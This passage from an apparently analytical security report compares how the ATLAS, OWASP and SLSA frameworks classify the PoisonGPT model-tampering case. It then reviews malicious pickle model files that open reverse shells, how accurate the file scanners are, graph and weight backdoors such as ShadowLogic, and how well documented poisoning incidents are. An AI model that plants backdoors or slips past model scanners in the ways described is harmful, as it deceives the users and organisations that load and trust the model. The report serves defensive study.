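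| 5 | Users could download it and build it into applications | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Model (AML.T0010.003) | Initial Access |
| 6 | Users may lose trust in the application | Erode AI Model Integrity (AML.T0031) | Impact |
| 7 | Users may lose trust in EleutherAI or in AI generally | External Harms: Reputational Harm (AML.T0048.001) | Impact |

Mithril carried out the first four steps. MITRE describes the other three as possible consequences. Software that counts case studies by technique would still count PoisonGPT as an instance of Initial Access, although MITRE names no victim.

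MITRE mentions the lookalike name in the description of step 4 but doesn't give it a step of its own or cite Masquerading (AML.T0074), so a search of the case studies for that technique will not find PoisonGPT. This seems like an omission, since the name would have led a user to the wrong model.

The case study also has no step for the false answer itself. Steps 6 and 7 cover loss of trust, which follows only if somebody discovers the error. A student who believes the answer and never learns it is false suffers a different harm. MITRE could reasonably have added its sub-technique for harm to users (AML.T0048.003), which it cites in other case studies for identity theft and leaked personal data.

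MITRE records the PoisonGPT weight edit under AI Attack Staging, but it records the change to the model in the mobile-app case under Persistence. The techniques cited for both changes belong to Manipulate AI Model, which has both tactics, so when an analyst compares the two attacks by tactic, part of the difference comes from the choice of label. Step 4 also cites a technique that MITRE created in July 2026, three years after the upload. Older copies of the case study must use another identifier for this step, most likely the withdrawn AML.T0058, Publish Poisoned Models.

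### Three OWASP entries and one SLSA threat

In OWASP's 2026 list, the edit belongs under Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05:2026), and the lookalike account and the download belong under Supply Chain (LLM04:2026). Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, reports that OWASP widened the supply-chain entry to cover a model that is not what it is claimed to be, which describes the EleuterAI upload almost exactly.

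PoisonGPT's false answer fits Misinformation (LLM07:2026). According to Respan, this entry covers wrong or misleading output that appears credible enough to influence a person or an automated process. It doesn't require an attacker. Invicti's example is a coding assistant that invents a vulnerability and files an urgent ticket, which takes up three hours of an engineer's time. LLM07:2026 therefore covers the harm that PoisonGPT could do, but not the fact that somebody planted the error.

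The corresponding entries in OWASP's 2025 list are LLM04 for the edit, LLM03 for the upload and download, and LLM09 for the answer. The 2023 list's poisoning entry covered only data, so Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (LLM05) was the best fit for everything except the answer, which was closest to Overreliance (LLM09). In OWASP's AI Exchange, the tampered upload falls under supply-chain model poisoning (3.1.3).

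PoisonGPT most clearly matches SLSA's threat H, package selection, where a user picks the wrong package. Nobody changed EleutherAI's code, interfered with its training or broke into its account, so threats B to G don't apply to the original model. If a user knowingly chose EleuterAI and believed it was an honest publisher, the problem would be threat A, a malicious producer.

| Framework | Edit | Impersonation | Download | False answer |
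|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, 2026.07 | AML.T0018.000 | Mentioned under AML.T0115.001 | AML.T0010.003 | Only the resulting loss of trust |
| OWASP LLM list, 2026 | LLM05 | LLM04 | LLM04 | LLM07 |
| SLSA 1.2 | A, if the user accepts EleuterAI as the producer | H | H | Not covered |

Huynh and Hardouin used the case to argue for provenance. They pointed out that publishing the whole training process would not let users verify the weights, because repeating the training exactly is impractical. A much simpler check would have caught PoisonGPT: comparing the hash of its weight file with that of the original GPT-J, which was public. A signature check would also have rejected it if EleutherAI had signed its model and the user had required a signature from EleutherAI.

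Both checks depend on the user getting the name right at least once. A user who copied the expected hash from the EleuterAI page would have verified the fake model. Training provenance would matter more if Mithril had published the same weights as its own improved version of GPT-J, because users would then expect the file to differ from the original.

Respan says that testing for supply-chain and poisoning risks requires access to the build pipeline and the model registry, while some other entries can be tested by talking to the application. PoisonGPT supports this advice, because a tester talking to the model would find the edit only if they happened to ask about the moon landing, but would see the misspelled account name in the registry immediately.

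### OWASP's 2026 appendix

A crosswalk between ATLAS and the OWASP list should map the techniques in MITRE's PoisonGPT case study to the OWASP entries that apply. The pairings below come from comparing the case study with the scope of the 2026 entries, not from a published crosswalk.

| OWASP entry, 2026 | ATLAS techniques in the case study | Difference in scope |
|---|---|---|
| LLM04 Supply Chain | AML.T0115.001 and AML.T0010.003 | LLM04 also covers software packages and conversion pipelines |
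| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | AML.T0018.000 | LLM05 also covers poisoned data and retrieved documents |
| LLM07 Misinformation | AML.T0031 and AML.T0048.001 | LLM07 also covers errors that nobody planted |
| No entry | AML.T0002.001 and AML.T0042 | These are the attacker's preparations |

Each entry in OWASP's 2025 edition had links to other frameworks. The Data and Model Poisoning entry linked to AML.T0018 under its old name, and the link still leads to the parent of the technique that MITRE uses for PoisonGPT.

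According to Invicti, the 2026 edition replaces these links with one appendix that maps all ten risks to nine external frameworks and states the version of each. Besides ATLAS, the nine include ATT&CK, MITRE's list of software weaknesses (CWE), two NIST documents and OWASP's agentic list. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* also gives the number as nine. Neither account lists the ATLAS techniques mapped to LLM04:2026 or LLM05:2026, and OWASP's release page mentions ATLAS but doesn't list them either. A team should take the mappings from the appendix, not from a vendor's summary.

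The first thing to check in the appendix is its ATLAS version. OWASP released the list on 3 August 2026, three days after MITRE created AML.T0115, so the appendix probably relies on earlier data. If so, the natural match for Mithril's upload would be AML.T0058, now withdrawn. AML.T0018 would still apply, but under its older, narrower definition.

Invicti presents fixed versions as a way to stop references from drifting when frameworks change. Fixed versions at least let a reader see which definitions OWASP compared, but because ATLAS has monthly releases, a fixed mapping soon needs an accompanying list of replaced identifiers.

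### The September crosswalk

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (1 September 2026), a separate and much larger open-source resource, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to 25 frameworks, including ATLAS, the EU AI Act, and NIST and ISO documents. OWASP recommends it for finding relevant controls and assessing gaps in coverage. As with the appendix, OWASP's summary gives no technique-level pairs, so it does not show how the crosswalk would classify PoisonGPT.

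The summary describes all 25 frameworks as sources of controls, which is only loosely true of ATLAS. ATLAS mostly lists attacker techniques, although it also suggests mitigations. For example, Poison AI Model is an attack technique, and permitting only approved publishers is one way to prevent it. A user who exports the crosswalk into a compliance tool should check what kind of item each ATLAS identifier refers to, or the tool may list an attack as a safeguard.

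The crosswalk has also changed quickly. The Pkg Stats listing for its software package, *genai-security-crosswalk*, describes version 2.0.0 as covering 17 frameworks. That version predates the 2026 LLM list, so its LLM04 is Data and Model Poisoning, while LLM04:2026 is Supply Chain. A team that confused the two would not notice when looking up PoisonGPT, because both entries apply to it. The team would be more likely to notice if it looked up an ordinary malicious software package and got advice about poisoned training data.

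Old ATLAS names are common in related material too. *Framework Mappings*, an index of research papers on the GitHub account of the crosswalk's creator, uses "ML Supply Chain Compromise", "Backdoor ML Model" and "Poison Training Data". It also labels AML.T0000 as Reconnaissance and AML.T0001 as Resource Development. In the July 2026 data, those two names belong to the tactics AML.TA0002 and AML.TA0003, while AML.T0000 is a technique for searching technical databases. The crosswalk itself may not contain these errors, but they are a good reason to check any copied identifier against MITRE's file.

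### The table in ThreMoLIA

*ThreMoLIA* (Jedrzejewski, Fucci and Adamov, 2025) proposes using language models to help with threat modelling, the process of identifying threats to a system and choosing responses. Its table matches seven ATLAS techniques to four OWASP entries. Prompt injection, self-replicating prompts and jailbreaks, for example, all fall under Prompt Injection.

The table has no match for any part of PoisonGPT. Jedrzejewski and colleagues describe Training Data Poisoning and Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in their text, but the table includes neither. It probably omits them because its seven techniques all specifically concern language models, whereas the ATLAS techniques for poisoning and supply-chain compromise apply to every kind of AI. Their absence therefore does not show that the frameworks are unrelated on these points.

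The paper dates from April 2025, after OWASP released the 2025 list, but it uses the 2023 titles and numbers. One of its four entries, Insecure Plugin Design (LLM07 in 2023), is no longer a separate risk. In the 2026 list, LLM07 is Misinformation, the entry that fits PoisonGPT's false answer. Matching the table to the 2026 list by number alone would therefore link PoisonGPT's false statement about the moon landing to the ATLAS technique for compromised plugins.

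The available mappings agree on little beyond AML.T0018. OWASP's 2025 poisoning entry and *Framework Mappings* both use that identifier for backdoored models and give it the old name. ThreMoLIA has no entry for model tampering, so it neither supports nor contradicts them.

### Related entries and equal ones

A match in a crosswalk can show that two entries are related, so an analyst who starts with one should read the other. For example, a developer who knows only the OWASP list could start from LLM05:2026, find Poison AI Model, and from there reach MITRE's PoisonGPT case study, which has separate steps for upload and download.

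But matched entries may not have the same scope, and none of the pairs derived from PoisonGPT do. A company that blocks account names resembling those of known publishers has a control against part of LLM04:2026, and a crosswalk might lead it to mark AML.T0010.003 as covered. That technique also includes malicious models from publishers who use their own names, which the control would not stop.

Following a chain of matches between frameworks can also lead to a wrong classification. The 2025 poisoning entry links to AML.T0018, one part of which now covers malware embedded in a model file. That link doesn't justify filing such malware under LLM05:2026, the 2026 poisoning entry, because the 2026 list treats unsafe model files as a supply-chain problem.

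Counts don't convert reliably either. Under the pairings above, two of PoisonGPT's seven steps match LLM04, one matches LLM05, two match LLM07 and two have no match. A dashboard that added these up would report five OWASP findings for one edited model. An organisation that wants totals should count incidents first, then attach every identifier that applies to each.

OWASP and other crosswalk authors could prevent many of these mistakes by recording whether two entries are equal, one contains the other, or they only overlap. Each pair also needs the edition of both frameworks and the most specific identifier available. For Mithril's edit, they could replace "LLM05 = AML.T0018" with "LLM05:2026 overlaps with AML.T0018.000 in ATLAS 2026.07", which will still make sense after the next renumbering.

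## Malicious model files and the backdoors that scanners do not look for

PoisonGPT changed a model's answers without compromising the user's computer. Most of the malicious models that security companies have reported on Hugging Face instead run an attacker's code on the user's computer when loaded, though the model itself may work normally. Vendors and journalists often call both kinds "backdoored" or "poisoned", so a team that has checked for one can easily believe it has checked for the other.

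### How loading a model can run a program

To share a model, a developer has to convert it from objects in memory into a file, a step called serialization. Python's built-in format for this is pickle. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and Python carries them out as it reads the file.

Kellas, Li and colleagues explain in *PickleBall* (2025) that two kinds of pickle instruction make loading a model file dangerous. One imports a Python function by name, and the other calls it with arguments that the file supplies. A legitimate model file needs both to rebuild its weights, but an attacker can use them to run an operating-system command with the user's permissions. The attack requires no software flaw, because pickle is designed to execute these instructions.

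Researchers have warned about the problem since 2011, but pickle remains popular because it can save almost any Python object. PyTorch, the main library for developing neural networks, uses it to save models.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. It stores only the values of the weights, so the file contains no instructions to run. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli note in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) that safetensors cannot save a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run. Users have to get the architecture elsewhere, usually from program code.

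Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found them in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure covers repositories of every age and the second only new ones, so the two do not show a one-year fall, but they do suggest that newer publishers prefer other formats. The older files are still heavily used. In the earlier study, repositories that offered only pickle files had more than 400 million downloads a month.

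### What JFrog and ReversingLabs found

JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, published in early 2024, describes the best-known case. A new user called baller423 had uploaded a PyTorch model that opened a reverse shell when someone loaded it. A reverse shell connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's computer.

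The attacker's address belonged to a South Korean research network, which JFrog took as a possible sign that researchers were involved. JFrog then found nearly identical code in a model from another account, whose page told people not to download it. To learn more, JFrog set up an isolated computer with fake secrets and let it connect to the attacker's server. The connection ended after a day, and nobody had sent a command.

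JFrog reported about 100 malicious models and said the count included only "real, harmful payloads". In the same article, however, it said most of the "malicious" payloads were attempts by researchers or bug hunters to show that they could run code, including one that opened the calculator on a Mac. According to Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024), most of the 100 appeared to be harmless demonstrations, and ten were truly malicious. The figure of 100 is therefore better treated as a count of models that ran unwanted code, and ten as the count of attacks.

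ReversingLabs (2025), another security company, announced in February 2025 that it had found two models with reverse shells that Hugging Face's scanner had not marked as unsafe. ReversingLabs had reported them on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and improved its scanner. These models also looked more like a test of a method than a campaign against particular victims.

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of supply-chain attacks lists this case, titled *nullifAI*, under "Trust and Signing". That label could mislead readers about the remedy, since the uploader could have signed the files too.

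Both discoveries show that working malware was available on the hub. The evidence that it harmed anyone is weaker. It comes mainly from JFrog's case, in which users complained about another model from the second account and JFrog inferred that those users were victims.

### Malicious, unsafe and merely suspicious

Larger scans give very different totals, mainly because they count different things. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, ran a scanner for over three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a financial technology company. They found 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, or about one in 7,700. The threats included reverse shells and theft of browser credentials. They also found nine malicious loading scripts among 176,000 datasets. Such a script runs when a user loads the dataset, so a dataset can infect a computer even if none of its examples is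 poisoned.

Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in isolation and recorded what each one did. Their tool flagged 86 files, and manual review confirmed 14 as malicious. Nine of the 14 opened reverse shells using the same code. The other five did little harm. Three opened a web browser, one listed the files in a folder and one printed a taunt. The remaining 72 flagged files opened a network connection within the same computer and closed it immediately.

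The totals are far higher when a company counts warnings. By April 2025, Protect AI had found 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models on the hub, according to its *4M Models Scanned*. That is more than 500 times as many models as Zhao and colleagues found to be malicious, though Protect AI's collection was perhaps twice as large. In an earlier scan of over 400,000 models, Protect AI found 3,354 that used functions able to run arbitrary code, 1,347 of which Hugging Face had not marked as unsafe. Neither total is a count of malware, because legitimate models use some of the same functions.

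Qin and colleagues collected Hugging Face's scan results for 8,859 files from recent, popular repositories. Hugging Face rated 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues judged all 21 "unsafe" files to be benign.

Casey and colleagues report that 59% of the model files in 4,023 popular repositories used an unsafe format. Their definition of unsafe includes NumPy arrays and ONNX, a format for moving models between software libraries, but Zhao and colleagues list both as not known to be vulnerable to code injection. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an attack. In Casey and colleagues' ONNX test, the attack worked only if the user loaded the model and also ran text stored in the file's description. The 59% figure measures exposure, and the infection rate is several orders of magnitude lower.

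### How well scanners and safer loaders work

Most scanners read a file without loading it and look for functions that could be dangerous. A restricted loader instead calls only the functions on a list of permitted ones. PyTorch includes one, the weights-only unpickler, and has used it by default since version 2.6.

In 2025, Kellas and colleagues tested four tools, including their own PickleBall, on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. In 2026, Qin and colleagues tested four tools, including their own DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious models.

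| Tool | Type | Test | Malicious models missed | Benign models flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 2025 | 10.7% | 6.3% |
| ModelTracer | Scanner that loads the model | 2025 | 47.6% | 0% |
| PyTorch weights-only unpickler | Restricted loader | 2025 | 0% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | Restricted loader | 2025 | 0% | 20.2% |
| ModelScan | Scanner | 2026 | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Scanner | 2026 | 0% | 28.7% |
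| Fickling | Scanner | 2026 | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Scanner | 2026 | 0% | 0.7% |

The 2026 percentages leave out models that a tool could not analyse. ModelScan failed to process about a fifth of the models, so its miss rate covers only the rest. A team should check whether its scanner reports "no threat found" and "could not scan" as separate results.

Casey and colleagues counted 14 malicious files using the tool ModelTracer, so the count may be too low if the tool missed any. They checked a random sample of 383 models by hand and found none that it had missed. But a clean sample of that size is compatible with up to about 0.8% of models having been missed, or roughly 100 of the 12,973.

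DITTO does better than the older scanners because it examines how a file uses a function. For example, the object detector YOLO11 uses a general-purpose Python function that also appears in attacks, and all three other scanners in the 2026 test flagged it. DITTO uses a language model to judge the context, which takes about four seconds per file. Its accuracy depends on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models with GPT-4.1-nano but classified every model correctly with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

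Even a very accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms when malware is rare. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found, 100,000 models would include about 13 malicious ones. A scanner that caught all 13 and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the others would raise about 713 alerts, of which fewer than 2% would be real. Staff who see hundreds of false alarms may start to dismiss warnings without reading them.

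Restricted loaders avoid this problem because nobody has to judge an alert, but they stop some legitimate models from loading. Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories had at least one model that PyTorch's loader would reject. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their models will load. PickleBall analyzes a library's source code to find which functions its models need, and allows only those. It loaded 79.8% of the benign test models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader, and added about 2% to the loading time.

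### Backdoors in the computation graph

All of these tools look for code that could harm the computer. In October 2024, HiddenLayer's *A Novel Method for Implanting Codeless Backdoors in AI Models* announced an attack that needs no such code. The company, which sells security software for AI, calls it ShadowLogic.

ShadowLogic is an architectural backdoor. It adds calculations to the model's computation graph, which an ONNX file stores together with the weights.

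HiddenLayer first demonstrated this kind of backdoor on ResNet, a common image classifier. The added calculations check for pure red pixels and, if there are any, push the output towards "tench", a kind of fish. The backdoored model gave eleven test pictures their normal labels, but labelled all eleven "tench" when a red square was added. The original model labelled the pictures with red squares correctly, so the square alone did not cause the errors.

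In a second version, the graph changed every "German shepherd" result to "Pomeranian" without needing a mark on the picture. HiddenLayer treats the model's original answer as the trigger. This is better described as tampering without a trigger, by the test applied to PoisonGPT, because the altered model never labels a German shepherd correctly and one ordinary photograph of the breed would expose it.

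The other demonstrations are clearer examples of backdoors. An altered YOLO detector stopped reporting a person when a cup was also visible, and an altered Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, produced a fixed sentence when the prompt contained a trigger word. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) later described using the method to bypass a language model's safeguards.

In *Persistent Backdoors*, Ring and Divyanshu (2025) compared a graph backdoor with a weight backdoor in a small network that detects people. A red square was supposed to make the network report that nobody was there. Ring and Divyanshu then fine-tuned both backdoored networks on clean images.

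| Network | Clean accuracy | Triggered images with the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| Graph backdoor | 76.8% | 100% |
| Graph backdoor, then fine-tuning | 77.4% | 100% |
| Weight backdoor | 67.4% | 73.8% |
| Weight backdoor, then fine-tuning | 77.3% | 35.7% |

Ring and Divyanshu say that fine-tuning more than halved the effect of the weight backdoor. The first row suggests that it removed the effect completely, because the network without a backdoor gave the same answer about as often. But this was a weak example of a weight backdoor, because it reduced clean accuracy by nine points, whereas none of the traffic-sign backdoors in *BadNets* reduced average accuracy by more than three. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how well a carefully made weight backdoor would survive fine-tuning.

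The result for the graph is more convincing because it agrees with the finding in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that such backdoors survive even retraining from scratch.

Unlike a weight backdoor, a graph backdoor is visible to anyone who opens the ONNX file in a graph viewer, where it appears as an extra branch. Reviewers can compare a standard design such as ResNet with a trusted copy, but a custom model has no such reference, and an unusual branch may be a legitimate part of its design. Ring and Divyanshu report that HiddenLayer's ModelScanner, a different product from ModelScan, detects these backdoors. That claim is hard to check independently because Childress and colleagues found no mainstream benchmark with labelled examples of structural backdoors.

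### Code, graph and weights compared

| | Code that runs on loading | Changed graph | Weight backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it attacks | The computer that loads the file | The model's answers | The model's answers |
| Evidence in the file | Calls to functions that the model should not need | Extra calculations | Numbers that look like any other weights |
| File scanner | Usually reveals it | Reveals it only if the scanner examines graphs | Does not reveal it |
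| Safetensors | Keeps it out of the weight file | Does not store the graph, so the change must be elsewhere | Stores it unchanged |
| Signature | Reveals it if added after signing | Reveals it if added after signing | Reveals it if added after signing |
| Ordinary behavioural test | Unlikely to reveal it, and starting the test runs the code | Reveals it only if the trigger is present | Reveals it only if the trigger is present |

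Safetensors protects against graph backdoors only when the architecture comes from a source the user trusts. Ring and Divyanshu's graph backdoor began as a few lines in the Python code that defines the network. If they had published the weights in safetensors alongside that code, a user who ran the code would still have had the backdoor.

A model file format is usually called "safe" because it protects the computer that loads the file, but the model inside can still contain a backdoor. Zhao and colleagues can therefore be correct in listing ONNX as resistant to code injection, even though Ring and Divyanshu correctly show a backdoor inside an ONNX file.

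Behavioural tests are a poor way to find malware in model files because the malware need not affect the model. Casey and colleagues added a harmless test program to 10,096 model files and kept the original model in each file. Someone who checked only the models' answers would probably have noticed nothing.

Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes Sleepy Pickle, a technique in which code that runs when a model file is loaded corrupts a model on the user's machine. A company that finds malware in a model file should therefore clean the computer, change its passwords and replace any models the code could have reached.

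### When "scanned and safe" becomes "not backdoored"

ATLAS lists the three attacks as separate sub-techniques of Manipulate AI Model, so people need to cite the full identifier to distinguish them. A product that finds malicious pickle files covers Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002). If the vendor shortens that to AML.T0018, a buyer could reasonably think the product also finds weight backdoors. OWASP's lists make the same mistake easier by discussing unsafe files alongside hidden behaviour, under poisoning in 2025 and, for backdoors in the graph, under Supply Chain in 2026.

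Writing about malicious model files also uses the terms "backdoor", "poisoning" and "trojan". JFrog's "silent backdoor" is a reverse shell. Zhao and colleagues call their subject "malicious code poisoning", although it involves no poisoned training examples. DITTO's full name ends in "Trojanized Objects", but the tool looks only for harmful behaviour during loading, not for trojans in NIST's sense.

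Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains that the company provides scanners because some file formats allow arbitrary code execution. A "safe" label on the hub therefore refers to whether the file is safe to load.

Suppose a company downloads the hypothetical mail filter with the hidden phrase. The hub rates the file as safe, and a reviewer records on the approval form that the model has been checked for backdoors. Nobody then asks who trained the filter or on what data. When a message with the phrase gets through months later, the incident team may rule out the model because of that entry.

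A scanner warning can lead to the same mistake. If the filter arrives as a pickle file and the scanner flags it, an engineer may convert it to safetensors. This is good practice if done in isolation, and it clears the warning, but it also copies every weight, including those that carry the backdoor. The approval form should have separate questions about code that runs on loading and hidden behaviour, with "not tested" as an acceptable answer to the second.

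### Why file malware still comes first

A busy security team could argue that file malware deserves the effort because it is what attackers have actually put on model hubs. HiddenLayer, which has a commercial interest in graph backdoors, says that attackers have already used model files to deliver reverse shells and other intrusion tools. Kellas and colleagues cite research that found that the rate of malicious model uploads to Hugging Face increased fivefold in one year.

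File malware is also the easiest of the three to stop. Choosing the safetensors version takes almost no effort when the publisher offers one. Current versions of PyTorch restrict loading by default, and the older scanners take about a quarter of a second or less per file. A reverse shell can give an attacker immediate access to a company's machine, whereas an attacker who backdoors a filter has to wait for the company to deploy the filter.

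The reply is right that any organisation that downloads models should prefer safetensors, keep restricted loading switched on and scan the remaining files before it does anything more elaborate. But it is much weaker as evidence that weight backdoors are rare. Scanners have checked millions of model versions for dangerous functions, but nobody has searched the hub for hidden triggers on that scale, so the published counts would be the same whether the hub had no weight backdoors or several hundred.

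## Documented poisoning incidents and what they prove

A team can learn little from counts of malicious files about whether attackers use weight backdoors, so it has to turn to incident records. MITRE uses case studies to support its ratings of how well proven each technique is, and OWASP used several thousand incidents to adjust its 2026 ranking. These records include real attempts to corrupt what a model learns and a demonstration of backdoors in commercial apps, but they are much less useful for judging how often attackers plant backdoors.

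### ATLAS's maturity ratings

MITRE gives each ATLAS technique one of three maturity ratings. A technique is Feasible if it has worked in research, Demonstrated if it has worked in a realistic exercise, and Realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The ratings don't measure frequency or damage, so a technique that attackers have used once can have the same rating as one they use every day.

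MITRE can rate a technique and its sub-techniques differently. In the July 2026 data, it rates Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), the first step in the mail-filter attack, as Realized, but the sub-technique for datasets as only Demonstrated. It rates Search Open Technical Databases (AML.T0000) as Demonstrated and two of its three sub-techniques as Feasible.

The case behind a rating is more informative than the rating itself. Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) includes malware in model files as well as changes to weights, so a Realized rating for it could rest entirely on malware. Even a Realized rating for its sub-technique Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) would not prove that anyone had used a backdoor, because the sub-technique includes poisoning without a trigger.

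### Five poisoning cases in ATLAS

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users organised a campaign of abusive messages, Tay began posting similar ones, and Microsoft shut it down within a day and apologised. It is less certain how much the model had learned, because some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words, which requires no change to a model. There was no hidden trigger, and anyone reading Tay's posts could see the problem.

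VirusTotal is a service where people upload suspicious files and security companies share their verdicts. Around 2020, researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in samples of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a tool called metame to make many variants of a single file. The variants often would not run, but several antivirus vendors still labelled them as ransomware. Detectors trained on shared samples could learn the same error. Nobody identified the uploader, so the claim that this was a deliberate poisoning attack is an inference.

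The mobile-app case is the clearest example of a backdoor. A research team that included Microsoft staff showed how to add an architectural backdoor to an Android app by extracting its compiled model, inserting a small trigger detector and a conditional branch, and putting the model back. The team found 54 vulnerable apps on Google Play, including some that recognise banknotes or authenticate faces. It did not distribute altered apps to the public.

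A study by the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed container registries, which companies use to store packaged software that is ready to run. About 70% of them also let outsiders upload files. The exposed registries contained more than 1,000 distinct AI models. An attacker could have replaced a model with a backdoored copy, but the study provides no evidence that anyone did.

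The remaining case is a cost estimate for the expired-domain attack described earlier. Researchers led by Nicholas Carlini calculated in 2023 that, for about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of the public dataset LAION-400M. They showed that the attack was affordable but did not poison anyone's training data.

| Case | Who acted | Harm to a victim | Trigger-activated backdoor | Does the reporter sell a related product? |
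|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay (AML.CS0009) | Twitter users | Yes, to Microsoft and the people Tay insulted | No | Microsoft sells AI products, but was reporting its own failure |
| VirusTotal (AML.CS0002) | Unknown | Wrong labels; no further harm established | No | Yes, antivirus software |
| Mobile apps (AML.CS0013) | Researchers | No | Yes, architectural | Not directly |
| Container registries (AML.CS0028) | Trend Micro | None established | No | Yes, cloud and container security |
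| Expired domains (AML.CS0025) | Researchers | No | No, though the access would allow one | One researcher's employer sold AI security |

None of these cases involved both an outside attacker and a trigger. Tay and VirusTotal involved outside actors but had no trigger. PoisonGPT also had no trigger, and it was made by researchers. The one case with a trigger did not involve an attacker.

Trend Micro's commercial interest is not a reason to dismiss its finding, because anyone could check whether a registry accepted uploads without a password. But vendors have an incentive to move quickly from showing that an attack is possible to claiming that attackers are carrying it out. The registry case supports only the claim that an attack was possible.

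The next table shows the highest maturity rating that the cases discussed so far would justify. These ratings are inferences and may differ from MITRE's own, so a team citing a rating should take it from the maturity field in MITRE's latest data file.

| ATLAS entry | Best supporting case | Highest rating justified |
|---|---|---|
| Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Tay | Realized, if Tay learned from the campaign |
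| AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data (AML.T0010.002) | VirusTotal | Realized, if the uploads were deliberate |
| Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | PoisonGPT | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) | Mobile apps | Demonstrated |
| Insert Backdoor Trigger (AML.T0043.004) | Mobile apps | Demonstrated |
| Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) | Reverse shells in models on Hugging Face | Realized |
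| Publish Poisoned AI Artifacts: Models (AML.T0115.001) | The same models | Realized for malware; Demonstrated for altered weights, through PoisonGPT |

The single rating in the last row can mislead. A reader who sees "Realized" beside "poisoned" could reasonably conclude that attackers had published backdoored weights, but the supporting case was a reverse shell.

### OWASP's 7,714 incidents

OWASP had much more evidence for its 2026 LLM list. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records, of which 6,639 had enough detail and about 14% did not. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, said this was the first time in three years that it had enough data to influence the ranking.

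OWASP gave the practitioners' vote three-quarters of the weight and incident data one-quarter. Help Net Security reports that the project leads said "one noisy year of data" should not overturn practitioners' judgment. An entry could still move when the data differed sharply from the vote.

According to Invicti, misinformation ranked near the bottom in the practitioner vote but near the top in the incident record. That was the widest gap on the list, and misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone.

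OWASP kept prompt injection first and explained its low count as a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine quotes the report as saying that teams fight injection hard, "so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible, but it makes the ranking difficult to test, because both a high count and a low one can be taken as evidence that a risk is serious.

To produce its ranking from "75% vote, 25% data", OWASP must have combined something other than positions, such as the share of votes and incidents, or made a further adjustment. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data, so averaging positions with those weights would have given it a score of at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive Information Disclosure, where Invicti says vote and data fully agreed, would have scored 2 if it was second in both. The lower score would win, so prompt injection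 would have lost first place.

### Where poisoning and the supply chain stood

In the final ranking, Supply Chain is fourth and Data and Model Poisoning is fifth. OWASP's announcement and coverage by Help Net Security, Infosecurity Magazine, Invicti and Respan do not give either entry's separate ranks in the vote and in the data. They mainly cover entries whose two ranks were close or differed most.

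Poisoning's fifth place does not show whether many incidents were recorded or hardly any, because the ranking combines votes with data. For example, a risk with 60 points out of 100 in the vote and none in the data would have a combined score of 45, the same as a risk with 45 points in both. Fifth place is therefore not evidence that attackers often poison models.

Separate positions would still leave the number of backdoors unknown. Respan describes fine-tuning subversion, which OWASP added to the poisoning entry in 2026, as using the tuning process to remove safety behaviour or install triggers. Removing safety behaviour from an open model is quite different from planting a backdoor, because the person who does it often wants to use the resulting model and has no reason to hide the change. If a classifier counted both as poisoning, the total could rise without any new backdoors.

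An incident caused by a backdoored model can also be filed under another entry. If the customer-service model gives out a fraudulent phone number, the company using it will probably record a wrong answer, and a classifier working from that record could reasonably choose Misinformation. It could choose poisoning only if somebody had examined the model and recorded the cause. Most misinformation incidents are probably ordinary errors, but an undiagnosed backdoor of this kind would be filed under the same category.

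OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents partly to teams blocking the attacks. Far fewer teams test downloaded weights for hidden triggers, so a low count of backdoor incidents more likely reflects a lack of searching than successful defence.

### What GitHub's advisories count as supply chain

GitHub security advisories, which are public notices about flaws in software packages, show what the supply-chain category can contain. In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) collected 295 advisories that mentioned language-model components and were published between January 2025 and January 2026.

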